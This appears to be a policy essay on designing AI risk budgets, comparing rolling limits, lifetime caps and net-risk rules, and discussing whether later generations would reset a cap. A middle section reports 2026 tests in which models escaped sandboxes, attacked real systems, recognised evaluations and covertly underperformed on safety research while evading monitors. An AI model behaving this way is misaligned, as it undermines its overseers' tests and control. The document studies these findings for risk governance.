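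*Theories and Models*, a chapter on societal collapse, explains the astrophysicist J. R. Gott's method for estimating how long something will last from its age alone. If we have no reason to think that we are seeing something at a special moment, there is a 95% chance that we are in the middle 95% of its life. If people had lived with advanced AI for ten years, this rule would imply a 95% chance that the period will last between about three months and 390 years more. That range is too wide to guide policy. Gott's rule also gives the same predictions as a gamma belief with k = 1 and b close to zero, so it implies that the period is certain to end.

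Uncertainty about the hazard does make long survival more likely than it would be under a known, constant hazard equal to the starting estimate. At a known 0.5% a year, the chance of lasting 1,000 years would be 0.7%, compared with 30% for the second observer. A comment on *existential risk modelling with continuous time markov*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, applies this point to Ord's estimates, which already include his uncertainty about the rate. If his one in six risk for this century applied to every century, humanity would have a 16% chance of lasting ten centuries. If it instead meant a one in six chance that the world is very dangerous and a five in six chance that it is perfectly safe, the figure would be about 83%.

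### When a regulator caps its own estimate

A regulator cannot cap the true hazard if nobody knows it, so in practice it would cap its own best estimate of the probability of catastrophe in the coming year, given survival so far. Suppose the cap is 0.1% a year and developers always use the full allowance. The estimated chance of surviving each year is then 99.9%. The chance of surviving n years is the product of these yearly chances, so by the regulator's own estimates it is 0.999ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

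Learning from experience doesn't prevent eventual catastrophe under a constant rolling limit. Each year without a catastrophe lowers the estimated risk from existing systems, but developers can then run more systems or build more powerful ones until the estimate is back at the 0.1% limit.

This is consistent with the 50% chance of permanent survival under even odds, because developers can't keep the estimated risk constant forever. Suppose the regulator thinks a certain kind of AI is equally likely to be harmless however much people use it or to carry a 0.2% yearly risk at today's scale. The regulator's first estimate of the yearly risk is therefore 0.1%. As safe years pass, developers expand their use of the AI to keep the estimate at that level. After about 690 years, the regulator is 99.9% sure that this kind of AI is harmless, and no further expansion could bring the estimate back to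 0.1%. The chance of survival then levels off at about 50%.

Developers can therefore use the whole allowance forever only if they keep finding new risks that the regulator is unsure about. A new generation of models every year or so could plausibly supply these risks. If the regulator's estimates are always half the true figure, the chance of survival falls about twice as fast as it would with accurate estimates. If the estimates are too high, the true hazard could be falling fast enough to allow permanent survival even while the estimate stays at the cap.

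### What tests of AI models found in 2026

The clearest sign of falling risk comes from tests of whether models stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what they can reach. Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (November 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 was less inclined to escape than earlier models. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026), the model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched five months earlier. Another recent model, Opus 5.5, did so in 3.3%. This twelvefold fall in five months is fast, but with two recent models at about 3%, it is unclear whether progress is continuing or levelling off.

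In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organizations. When AISI replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, according to AISI's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

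That second change makes the first harder to trust. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic also looks for signs of this inside the model, and cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) quotes results from the company's automated audits. In 43% of transcripts, internal readings linked a belief that the situation was a test to a real choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much the belief changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because without that estimate nobody can correct the other test results for the belief's effect.

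Oversight may be weakening in other ways too. Developers increasingly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used AISI's tests of unreleased models to track the properties that make this monitoring possible, and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) had already concluded that progress in capabilities had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that some risks now appear during development, before release.

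In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items in a set of coding tasks when researchers described the work as safety research, compared with about 16% when they described matched tasks as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. If developers rely on AI to make later systems safe, a fault like this could hold back the improvement needed for the hazard to fall, without anyone noticing.

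Meanwhile, AI systems are becoming more capable and cheaper. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's previous Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. It also lists a price of $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), down from the $10 listed in June in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). So there is evidence that *a* is falling, but also that *N* and *s* are rising, and nobody has shown which is changing faster.

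### From test results to a yearly hazard

To convert the rate of 3.1% per test scenario into a yearly risk, we would need to know how often deployed models encounter similar opportunities to misbehave and how often misbehaving leads to a terminal catastrophe. Suppose they encountered a million such opportunities a year and misbehaved in 31,000 of them. The hazard would be about 3 in 100 million a year if each act had a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending in catastrophe, and about 0.3% a year if that chance were one in ten million. The test provides no evidence about which chance is closer to the truth.

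The choice of denominator matters a great deal even for incidents that have happened. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records. Its paper *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases of unauthorized access to real organizations' systems among about 141,000 transcripts, or about one case per 47,000 transcripts.

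The first search had missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth case turned up in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found the same four cases and no others of similar severity, a rate of about one in 120 million. This is about 2,500 times lower than the first rate, mostly because the wider search included hundreds of millions of transcripts in which such an incident was unlikely. Neither rate predicts how often models would do this in ordinary use, since all four cases came from hacking tests that a partner had accidentally connected to the internet.

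Awareness of being tested could distort the results in either direction. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it suspects a test and in 30% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluations but only 10% of real uses, it will misbehave in about 3.1% of evaluations and 27% of real uses. These numbers are invented, apart from the 96%, but they show how a good test result could hide a serious problem. Tests could also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, Claude had been told it was in a simulation, so it may have attacked real systems partly because it believed nobody could be hurt.

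Steady improvement in tests could also end suddenly. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models a system whose losses are zero while a randomly varying parameter stays below a threshold, and very large once it passes that threshold. The parameter might be the computing power used in training or the strength of attacks on the system. The chance of an extreme loss is then nearly the same as the chance of crossing the threshold. If the parameter follows a bell curve and the threshold is four standard deviations above the average, that chance is about 1 in 32,000. If the average moves one standard deviation closer to the threshold, the chance rises to about 1 in 740. Losses would be zero in nearly every test in both cases.

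Perrier assumes that such a threshold exists and leaves open what the parameter would be in a real AI system. His model is therefore a reason to distrust forecasts that assume no jump, but not a reason to expect one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. It also warns that awareness of testing might be more common than the company believes.

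Extrapolating from smaller disasters has a similar weakness. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal fitted a curve to the death tolls of terrorist attacks and extended it to the whole human population. The extended curve implied a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this number seriously, because the data span three orders of magnitude and the forecast extends seven beyond them. A very slight bend in the curve could change the estimate a thousandfold. For AI, the gap between the worst incident so far and a terminal catastrophe is at least as wide, and there are far fewer incidents to fit.

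Developers mostly give their overall judgments in words. In its June system card, Anthropic (2026) called the alignment risk from Mythos 5 "very low", after correcting an opening summary that had said "low" to match a later section. A regulator cannot add such ratings up over time. The August report calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely", and says that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take these phrases to mean a 5% chance of misalignment and a 40% chance that the safeguards fail, which gives a combined risk of 2%. Another might choose 0.5% and 30%, which gives 0.15%. These estimates differ by a factor of 13, and neither reader would know what period they cover.

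### What forecasters expect

Forecasters can combine all this evidence with their own judgment, but they disagree widely. According to *'Sock puppets'* in Forbes Australia, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He did not say how high. If he meant 20%, the risk would be about 7% a year.

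*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses much lower figures from a 2022 tournament on existential risk. Forecasts by superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, implied a 0.9% chance of human extinction before 2100 from causes other than engineered pandemics. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 0.012% a year, roughly 600 times lower than 7%. Part of the difference is that these forecasts were about extinction, and humans might survive an AI takeover. The superforecasters also answered four years earlier, before most of the progress that now worries Christiano.

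Forecasts of capability are easier to find. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a different panel for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), and the median expert expected AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming it does so at some point this century. Both forecasts would help us estimate s, but neither covers how often such systems would act dangerously.

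### How much depends on the assumed shape

Most forecasts cover a few decades, but the argument about rolling limits concerns centuries. Extending a forecast means assuming how the hazard will change after the forecast period. Suppose forecasters agree on a 5% risk of terminal catastrophe over the next 75 years. The table shows what this implies for the next 1,000 years.

| How the hazard behaves | Risk over 1,000 years |
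|---|---|
| Falls to zero after 75 years | 5% |
| Halves in each further 75-year period | 9.7% |
| Stays constant | 49.5% |
| Rises in proportion to time | 99.99% |

Disagreement about the first 75 years could not easily produce such a wide range. Even if some forecasters put the risk over that period at 2.5% and others at 10%, a constant hazard would give a risk of between 29% and 75% over 1,000 years.

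In 2026, Sepulveda-Jimenez made a much more thorough comparison of models for estimating how likely human civilization is to suffer an unrecoverable collapse, from any cause, within 1,000 years. One model follows the time of perils hypothesis. Another moves the world between a set of conditions, each with its own risks, and records which kind of catastrophe comes first. In the third, the hazard depends on how technological capability and governance develop, so risk can fall if governance improves, much as it does in the economic models of spending on safety.

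Sepulveda-Jimenez constrained all three models with the same evidence, using Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' work on human survival for the natural risk and the 2022 tournament for forecasts of extinction by 2100. The models' median chances of collapse within 1,000 years still ranged from about 1% to about 49%, equivalent to constant hazards of about 0.001% and 0.067% a year. This range was wider than the uncertainty within any single model and came almost entirely from the choice of model.

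The lowest figure is for a case labelled "post-alignment", so part of the range presumably reflects whether people solve the alignment problem, not only how modellers describe the same future. The forecasts also concern extinction, while the models predict collapse. Sepulveda-Jimenez added a parameter to connect the two and found that the evidence barely changed its assumed value. More forecasts of the same kind would therefore do little to narrow the range. Nobody has a test of whether the hazard falls as AI improves, though one would help much more.

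The way a modeller divides up the danger can change the result. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) assumes that civilizations face N independent threats and that, because we know nothing about what share of them survives each one, every share from zero to 100% is equally likely. The average chance of surviving all the threats is then 50% for one threat, 25% for two and about 3% for five. *Universal Doomsday* concludes that long-term prospects become bleak as the number of threats grows. But if a modeller split a single "AI" threat into misuse, loss of control and war between AI-equipped states, the average chance would fall from 50% to 12.5%, even though the modeller had learned nothing new about any of them.

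*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* reviews 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard and finds no single best way to produce them. Life insurers can estimate a person's chance of dying at each age because they have records of millions of deaths. In *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, Anders Sandberg applied the same methods to humanity's future and concluded that we know too little to make a sensible mortality table.

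## Which budget designs work if AI risk never falls

The evidence is inconclusive on whether AI risk is falling, so a regulator has to plan for the possibility that it never drops below some positive level. In that case, no rule can both let people use AI forever and keep total risk under a fixed limit. Every budget design gives up one of these aims, though it is not always obvious which.

### Three conditions that cannot all hold

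Consider three statements about the future:

- People use AI in every future year.
- Whenever people use AI, the yearly hazard is at least f, a fixed figure above zero.
- Cumulative risk never exceeds c, a fixed figure below 100%.

Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. If people use AI every year and the hazard is at least f, the chance of surviving n years is at most (1 − f)ⁿ. To keep cumulative risk within c, that chance must be at least 1 − c. Both can be true only while (1 − f)ⁿ is at least 1 − c, which means

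n ≤ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − f)

The right-hand side is finite for every f above zero and every c below 100%. After that many years, people must either have stopped using AI or have exceeded the cap. The table gives the approximate number of years until the budget runs out.

| Hazard floor | Cap of 1% | Cap of 10% | Cap of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 1 | 10 | 69 |
| 0.1% a year | 10 | 105 | 693 |
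| 0.01% a year | 100 | 1,054 | 6,931 |
| 1 in a million a year | 10,050 | 105,360 | 693,147 |

A looser cap only delays the date when the risk budget runs out. With a risk floor of 0.1% a year, even a 99% cap would be used up after about 4,600 years. Rationing AI use doesn't help much either. If people used AI in only one year out of ten, a 10% cap would last about 1,050 calendar years but still allow only 105 years of use.

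The proof covers catastrophes from every cause. A regulator who counted only those caused by AI could stay within a cap forever, because something else might end humanity first. For example, suppose AI had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and all other dangers together had the same chance. Humanity would be certain to perish eventually, with about a 50% chance that AI was the cause, so a 60% cap on the total probability of an AI-caused catastrophe would never be exceeded.

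### One case for every design

Suppose AI carries a hazard of exactly 0.1% a year for as long as people use it, and nobody can lower this. Suppose also, for now, that AI poses no danger once people stop using it. The table compares the designs under these assumptions. The last row is for a net-risk rule, which permits AI if it lowers the total danger from all causes. For that row, suppose also that other dangers would carry a hazard of 0.2% a year without AI, and that AI removes them.

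| Design | How long people can use AI | Risk over 1,000 years | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling limit of 0.1% a year | Forever | 63% | Zero |
| Lifetime cap of 10% | 105 years | 10% | 90% |
| Schedule starting at 1% and falling by a tenth a year | 22 years | 2.2% | 97.8% |
| 30-year window of 3%, after which AI stops | 30 years | 3% | 97% |
| 30-year window of 3%, after which AI continues | Forever | 63% | Zero |
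| Use shrinks by 1% a year, and the floor applies to each unit of use | Forever, in shrinking amounts | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| Net-risk rule | Forever | 63% (86% without AI) | Zero |

If AI risk has a floor of 0.1% a year, a rolling limit of 0.1% or more permits AI forever, while a limit of 0.09% bans it from the first day. A small disagreement about the right limit, or a small error in measuring the floor, can therefore decide whether AI is used permanently or not at all.

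If risk has no floor, developers who cannot meet a strict limit today could meet it later. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a cap on the monthly hazard from an AI company whose safety research builds up knowledge, with each unit of knowledge cutting the hazard by the same proportion. In the paper's main scenario, the hazard from the most advanced model would be about 57 times the cap without this knowledge. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, it would need at least 17.2 months to meet the cap. But if research could never cut the hazard more than tenfold, no amount of time would be enough, and the cap would amount to a permanent ban.

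The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes a proposal of this kind. Independent assessors would estimate the existential risk from each leading company, and the government could require each company to stay below 1% a month. This example comes from a scenario about the takeoff period, which runs from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In that scenario, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The project's assessors think regulation could reduce this chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

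Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would reach a total risk of 40% in about 17 months and 84% in five years. The proposed figure therefore makes sense only for a short and unavoidable period of danger, and the project calls it "enormously high". The project also acknowledges that assessments of near-term risk may give companies too little reason to do long-run safety research. This is a serious weakness because such research may be the only way to find out whether a floor is fixed.

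Under a lifetime cap, developers gain from reducing the annual risk only until it reaches the floor. If they ran a 0.5% risk each year, they would use up a 10% cap in 21 years. Cutting the risk to a floor of 0.1% would give them 84 more years of AI.

The declining schedule ends much sooner than the cap, even though its limits also add up to 10%. It allows a risk of 0.109% in year 22 but only 0.098% in year 23, which is below the floor. By then, developers running at the floor have taken a total risk of only 2.2%. They cannot use the rest because the schedule assigns it to years that have passed or to years whose limits are below the floor.

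Regulators could let developers carry unused allowances forward, which would extend AI use to about 100 years. The schedule would then effectively be a lifetime cap, and developers would lose most of the pressure to keep improving. Without carryover, if developers cannot get risk below 0.1%, everyone would find out within 22 years, while the total risk taken is still small.

A risk budget for a fixed window leaves out any risk after the window closes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) counts hazard only during takeoff. It explicitly assumes that the danger then ends, for example because an advanced AI still under human control helps to align its successors. That may be right. But if a risk of 0.1% a year remained, the chance of surviving both a full-speed takeoff and the next 1,000 years would be about 9%, compared with 25% for takeoff alone. The 75% risk figure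 for takeoff would be the same in either case.

### Using less AI each year

If the hazard comes from each unit of use, people can lower the total by using AI less. If use shrinks by 1% a year, the yearly hazards add up to 10%, the same total as when the hazard itself falls by 1% a year. The three-way conflict disappears because the floor applies to each unit of use rather than to a whole year.

However, all future use adds up to only 100 years at the starting rate. If a billion people used AI at first, the ration after 1,000 years would cover about 43,000 people. People would lose less if they learned to get more benefit from each unit of use. If the benefit per unit grew by about 1% a year, the total annual benefit would stay constant, provided that the danger per unit did not also grow.

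Nothing suggests that developers are heading this way. Gan's scenarios assume that computing power doubles every six months. Even if use fell, the hazard might not fall with it. A single superintelligence in one data centre might account for most of the risk of losing control, however few customers it served. If a hundredth of the original 0.1% annual hazard did not depend on use, a hazard of one in 100,000 a year would remain, and catastrophe would again be certain eventually.

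### When AI reduces other dangers

Under a net-risk rule, the test is whether humanity is safer with AI than without it. Caputo and colleagues accept that AI's benefits may outweigh some increases in risk, but consider those benefits hard to estimate. The net-risk rule counts only one benefit, a lower chance of catastrophe from other causes, so nobody has to weigh lives against income.

In the example, AI replaces a hazard of 0.2% a year with one of 0.1%. The expected time to catastrophe doubles from 500 to 1,000 years, and the chance of surviving a century rises from 82% to 90%. AI makes survival to any future date more likely, but catastrophe is still certain eventually. The rule selects the safer of the two futures even if neither is safe enough.

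The result also depends on estimates of AI's own risk and of how much AI reduces other dangers, and advocates of a new system could exaggerate that reduction. If AI only cut the other dangers from 0.2% to 0.15% a year, its own 0.1% would bring the total to 0.25%. The expected time to catastrophe would then fall to 400 years, and the rule would forbid AI.

A lifetime cap that counts only AI's own risk can make humanity less safe. If AI removed the other dangers, people who gave it up after 105 years would face a hazard of 0.2% a year from then on. Their chance of surviving 1,000 years from when they began using AI would be 15%, compared with 37% if they kept using it. A cap on risk from all sources would avoid this mistake, but nobody could comply with it forever, because the lowest available hazard is still 0.1% a year.

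Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticize earlier studies of the trade-off between growth and risk for treating stagnation as perfectly safe. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they find that when some risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a good reason to consider what would replace AI before banning it. But faster growth cannot create a chance of permanent survival if every later level of technology has the same hazard floor.

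### What happens when the budget runs out

A 10% lifetime cap gives humanity a 90% chance of permanent survival only if people stop using AI when the budget runs out and AI then stops being dangerous. If the risk floor comes from using existing systems, banning new ones is not enough. Hospitals, power stations and armies might have depended on AI for a century by then, and they would have to give it up.

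Even a ban on new systems would need far-reaching enforcement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a halt led by the United States and China that would keep current AI available. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would track existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers.

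They would also restrict research. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a system that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, so developers could train it without approval. Eventually, ordinary home computers might be enough. Restricting research would slow this, but a government would have to watch what thousands or tens of thousands of specialists were working on.

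Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until people can develop superintelligence safely, perhaps for decades, and they concede that keeping it in place for as long as necessary "may not be practical". A permanent hazard floor would make this problem harder, because the conditions for lifting the halt would never be met.

Rival governments might also find such an agreement harder to keep over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. At the start, the rival would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, which gives the leader time to discover the cheating and respond. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after two years the rival would need only 5.74 months. With less time to respond, the two countries need more monitoring. In Gan's example, the pause is worth the cost of monitoring to both countries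 only until month 18.9. Halving that cost extends this to month 31.8, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

Gan's dates depend on assumed national payoffs, so they are not forecasts. But the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that a permanent stop would have to limit the supply of computing power as well as its use. Scher and colleagues consider a stronger measure, in which countries would decommission existing chips and chip factories. A government that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others much more time to intervene.

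Suppose the stop has a 1% chance of collapsing in any year, and governments take ten years on average to restore it. While the stop is broken, AI carries its usual 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe. The expected time to catastrophe would be about 11,000 years, compared with 1,000 without the stop, but catastrophe would still be certain eventually. If the yearly chance of collapse instead fell by 2% of its value each year, the expected number of collapses over all future time would be 0.5, and they would add only about 0.5% to the total risk.

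Other dangers could remain after people stopped using AI. Someone might hide a copy of a dangerous model, or an AI system might have copied itself to computers that nobody checks. This hazard also has to fall fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite. In Gan's model of a pause, existing systems remain dangerous, but a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts their hazard to about 36% of its earlier level. If the hazard left after a stop began at 0.1% a year and fell that fast, it would add only about 0.1% in total. If it never fell, the stop would not prevent eventual catastrophe.

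A careful regulator would therefore keep part of the budget in reserve. With a total cap of 10%, people could use AI for 83 years at a cumulative risk of 8% and leave the rest for any risk that remains after they stop. A leftover risk that started at 0.04% a year and fell by 2% of its value each year would fit within the reserve. The regulator would have to estimate this leftover risk before the stop, when nobody had yet observed it.

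### The reset problem

Imagine that people adopt a 10% lifetime cap, use AI for 105 years and survive. The rule now requires them to stop. But the next 105 years carry the same risk that their ancestors accepted for the first 105, and they may ask why they should refuse it. If they grant themselves a new 10%, and their successors keep doing the same, the lifetime cap becomes a rolling limit, and the chance of survival falls to 81% after two budgets and 48% after seven.

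Computer scientists have met this problem in differential privacy, which adds random noise to data so that the results reveal little about any one person. A privacy budget limits how much the system may reveal. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) explains that the losses from separate submissions can add up, so a user needs to know how many submissions the system makes over the lifetime of a device. Apple's first system had a daily budget of 16. According to *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025), the total exceeded any meaningful guarantee after a few days.

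A budget that never renews has a different problem. According to *But Can You Use It?* (2024), a system that answers questions about private data eventually becomes useless unless its operators lift the cap or wait for new data. People who had spent their AI risk budget would have no equivalent of new data, so they would have to lift the cap or give up AI.

Each reset might look acceptable by itself. *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks* accepts a reviewer's point that two permissible actions can together be impermissible. For example, someone might have promised not to do both of two harmless actions. A second 10% budget could break the original promise in the same way. The difficulty is that the people who take the second risk are not the people who made the promise.

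### Will later generations keep to the plan?

Economists call a plan dynamically inconsistent if people will later want to abandon it even though they have learned nothing new. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, illustrates this with an example from Peter Hammond. Someone would most like to try an addictive drug and then stop. Never trying it would be second best, and addiction would be worst. But after trying the drug, this person will prefer to continue.

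A myopic person ignores the coming change of mind and ends up addicted. A sophisticated person foresees it and never tries the drug. A resolute person tries the drug and then stops as planned, despite wanting to continue.

The people who first adopt a lifetime cap could face a similar choice. Suppose they would most like to use AI for 105 years and then stop, but would rather never use it than use it until catastrophe. If they expect their descendants to reset the budget, the sophisticated choice is to do without AI from the start. To get the 105 years of benefits, they would have to either trust their descendants to be resolute or make a restart difficult, for instance by arranging for the chip factories to close when the budget ran out.

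Some risk of a reset is tolerable. If there were a 50% chance of a reset each time a 10% budget ran out, humanity would have an 82% chance of surviving forever, compared with 90% if there were no chance of a reset. With a 90% chance of a reset, that chance would fall to 47%. But these figures assume that a decision to stop is permanent. If every later generation had at least a 1% chance of resetting the budget, there would eventually be another reset.

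### The case for resetting

The best argument for a new budget is that decisions should depend on what can still happen. The survivors cannot reduce the risk that earlier generations took, and it did them no harm. If they would accept a 10% risk for a century of AI when starting fresh, it seems odd to refuse the same exchange because of a danger that has passed.

A theorem of Hammond's, as presented in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990), supports this way of thinking. Under some technical conditions, someone who always follows through on their plans and ignores past risks that can no longer affect what happens must be maximizing expected utility, which means weighting the value of each outcome by its probability.

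Under a lifetime cap, people must stop using AI once the total risk they have taken reaches a limit. Someone who maximizes expected utility would not stop for that reason. If the risk floor is constant, people in year 105 face the same future risks as people in year one, and if the benefits of AI are also the same, the maximizer will make the same choice in both years. They would stop in year 105 only if something else had changed. In Jones's model, for instance, the planner stops because people have become too rich to gain much from further growth.

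### The case for commitment

A defender of the cap can reply that past risk still matters. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argues that someone who does not maximize expected utility need not ignore a risk just because it is over. He considers such a risk consumed rather than irrelevant. In his best-known example, a mother with one treat and two children tosses a coin because that is fairer than choosing between them. The losing child asks for another toss, pointing out that the mother still prefers tossing a coin to choosing. She refuses because the child has already had a fair chance.

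One generation could likewise say that humanity has already taken its chance with AI. The comparison is imperfect because the losing child took part in the first toss, while people born in year 105 did not choose the first century's risk. But they did inherit its benefits, including any medicine and wealth AI had produced by then.

Gul and Lantto take a position between Hammond's and Machina's. They allow past risk to affect a decision if it changed the person's opportunities, since someone who has missed a prize may feel disappointed and choose differently. If all the original options are still available, they expect a rational person to choose as before. On one reading, this favours resetting, because survivors can still choose another 105 years of AI followed by a stop. But if we describe each option by its whole history, that choice now means 210 years of AI and a 19% total risk, which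 the people who set the cap had rejected. Gul and Lantto's condition does not settle which description to use.

Commitment also has practical advantages. The people deciding on a reset would have grown up with AI, and many would lose their income or medical care without it. They might also read too much into their own long survival, which would probably feel much more reassuring than it should. If they had first thought that AI was equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 0.1% yearly hazard, 105 safe years would raise the probability that it was harmless only from 50% to 52.6%.

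It would be reasonable to change the plan in response to real evidence about the hazard. Lotito's definition of inconsistency excludes changes made because of new information. Suppose researchers discovered in year 105 that the true hazard had always been 0.05% a year. The cumulative risk so far would be about 5.1%, roughly half the budget, so the original 10% cap would allow about 105 more years. If they instead found that the hazard had always been 0.2%, the cumulative risk would already be 19%, and people should have stopped about 52 years earlier.

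Correcting the accounts in this way keeps the cap in force, but resetting them just because no catastrophe has happened yet removes it. Developers would have an interest in presenting a reset as a correction. A regulator could guard against this by deciding in advance what evidence would justify a correction and applying the same standard to evidence that the hazard is higher than expected.

### Choosing a design for a purpose

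A constant rolling limit is a coherent choice for people who want each generation to face the same yearly danger and who accept that humanity will not last forever. They should set it low enough to make the expected future acceptably long. If AI risk can never fall below some floor, only a limit below that floor, which bans AI, can offer a chance of permanent survival.

A lifetime cap is coherent for people who want that chance and are also willing to give up AI one day. Shrinking use can serve the same purpose if the danger depends on the amount of use. A fixed window suits a danger that people expect to end, but its rules should say that AI use stops on the closing date unless someone shows that the danger has passed. A net-risk rule suits a society already in serious danger from other causes, provided the society aims to last longer rather than forever.

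A lifetime cap is valuable even if a regulator isn't sure that the risk has a floor. Suppose the regulator thinks the hazard is equally likely to stay at 0.1% a year forever or to start at 0.1% and fall by a tenth each year. Under a rolling limit of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving forever is 49.5%, and nearly all the risk comes from the case where the hazard never falls. Under a 10% lifetime cap that reliably stops AI use when it is reached, the chance is 94.5%. If the hazard does fall, the total risk is about 1%, so the cap is never reached and people can use AI forever.

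The declining schedule does even better, at 98.4%, and also permits permanent use if the hazard falls. But if the floor is real, it requires people to give up AI after 22 years instead of 105. The choice between them depends on how much the extra 83 years are worth and whether developers might need more than 22 years to reduce the hazard.

A regulator could also combine a lifetime cap with a rolling limit. A 10% lifetime cap alone would let developers take all of that risk in a single day. Adding a rolling limit of 0.1% a year would force them to spread it over at least 105 years, which would give researchers time to look for a way to reduce risk below the floor before the budget ran out.
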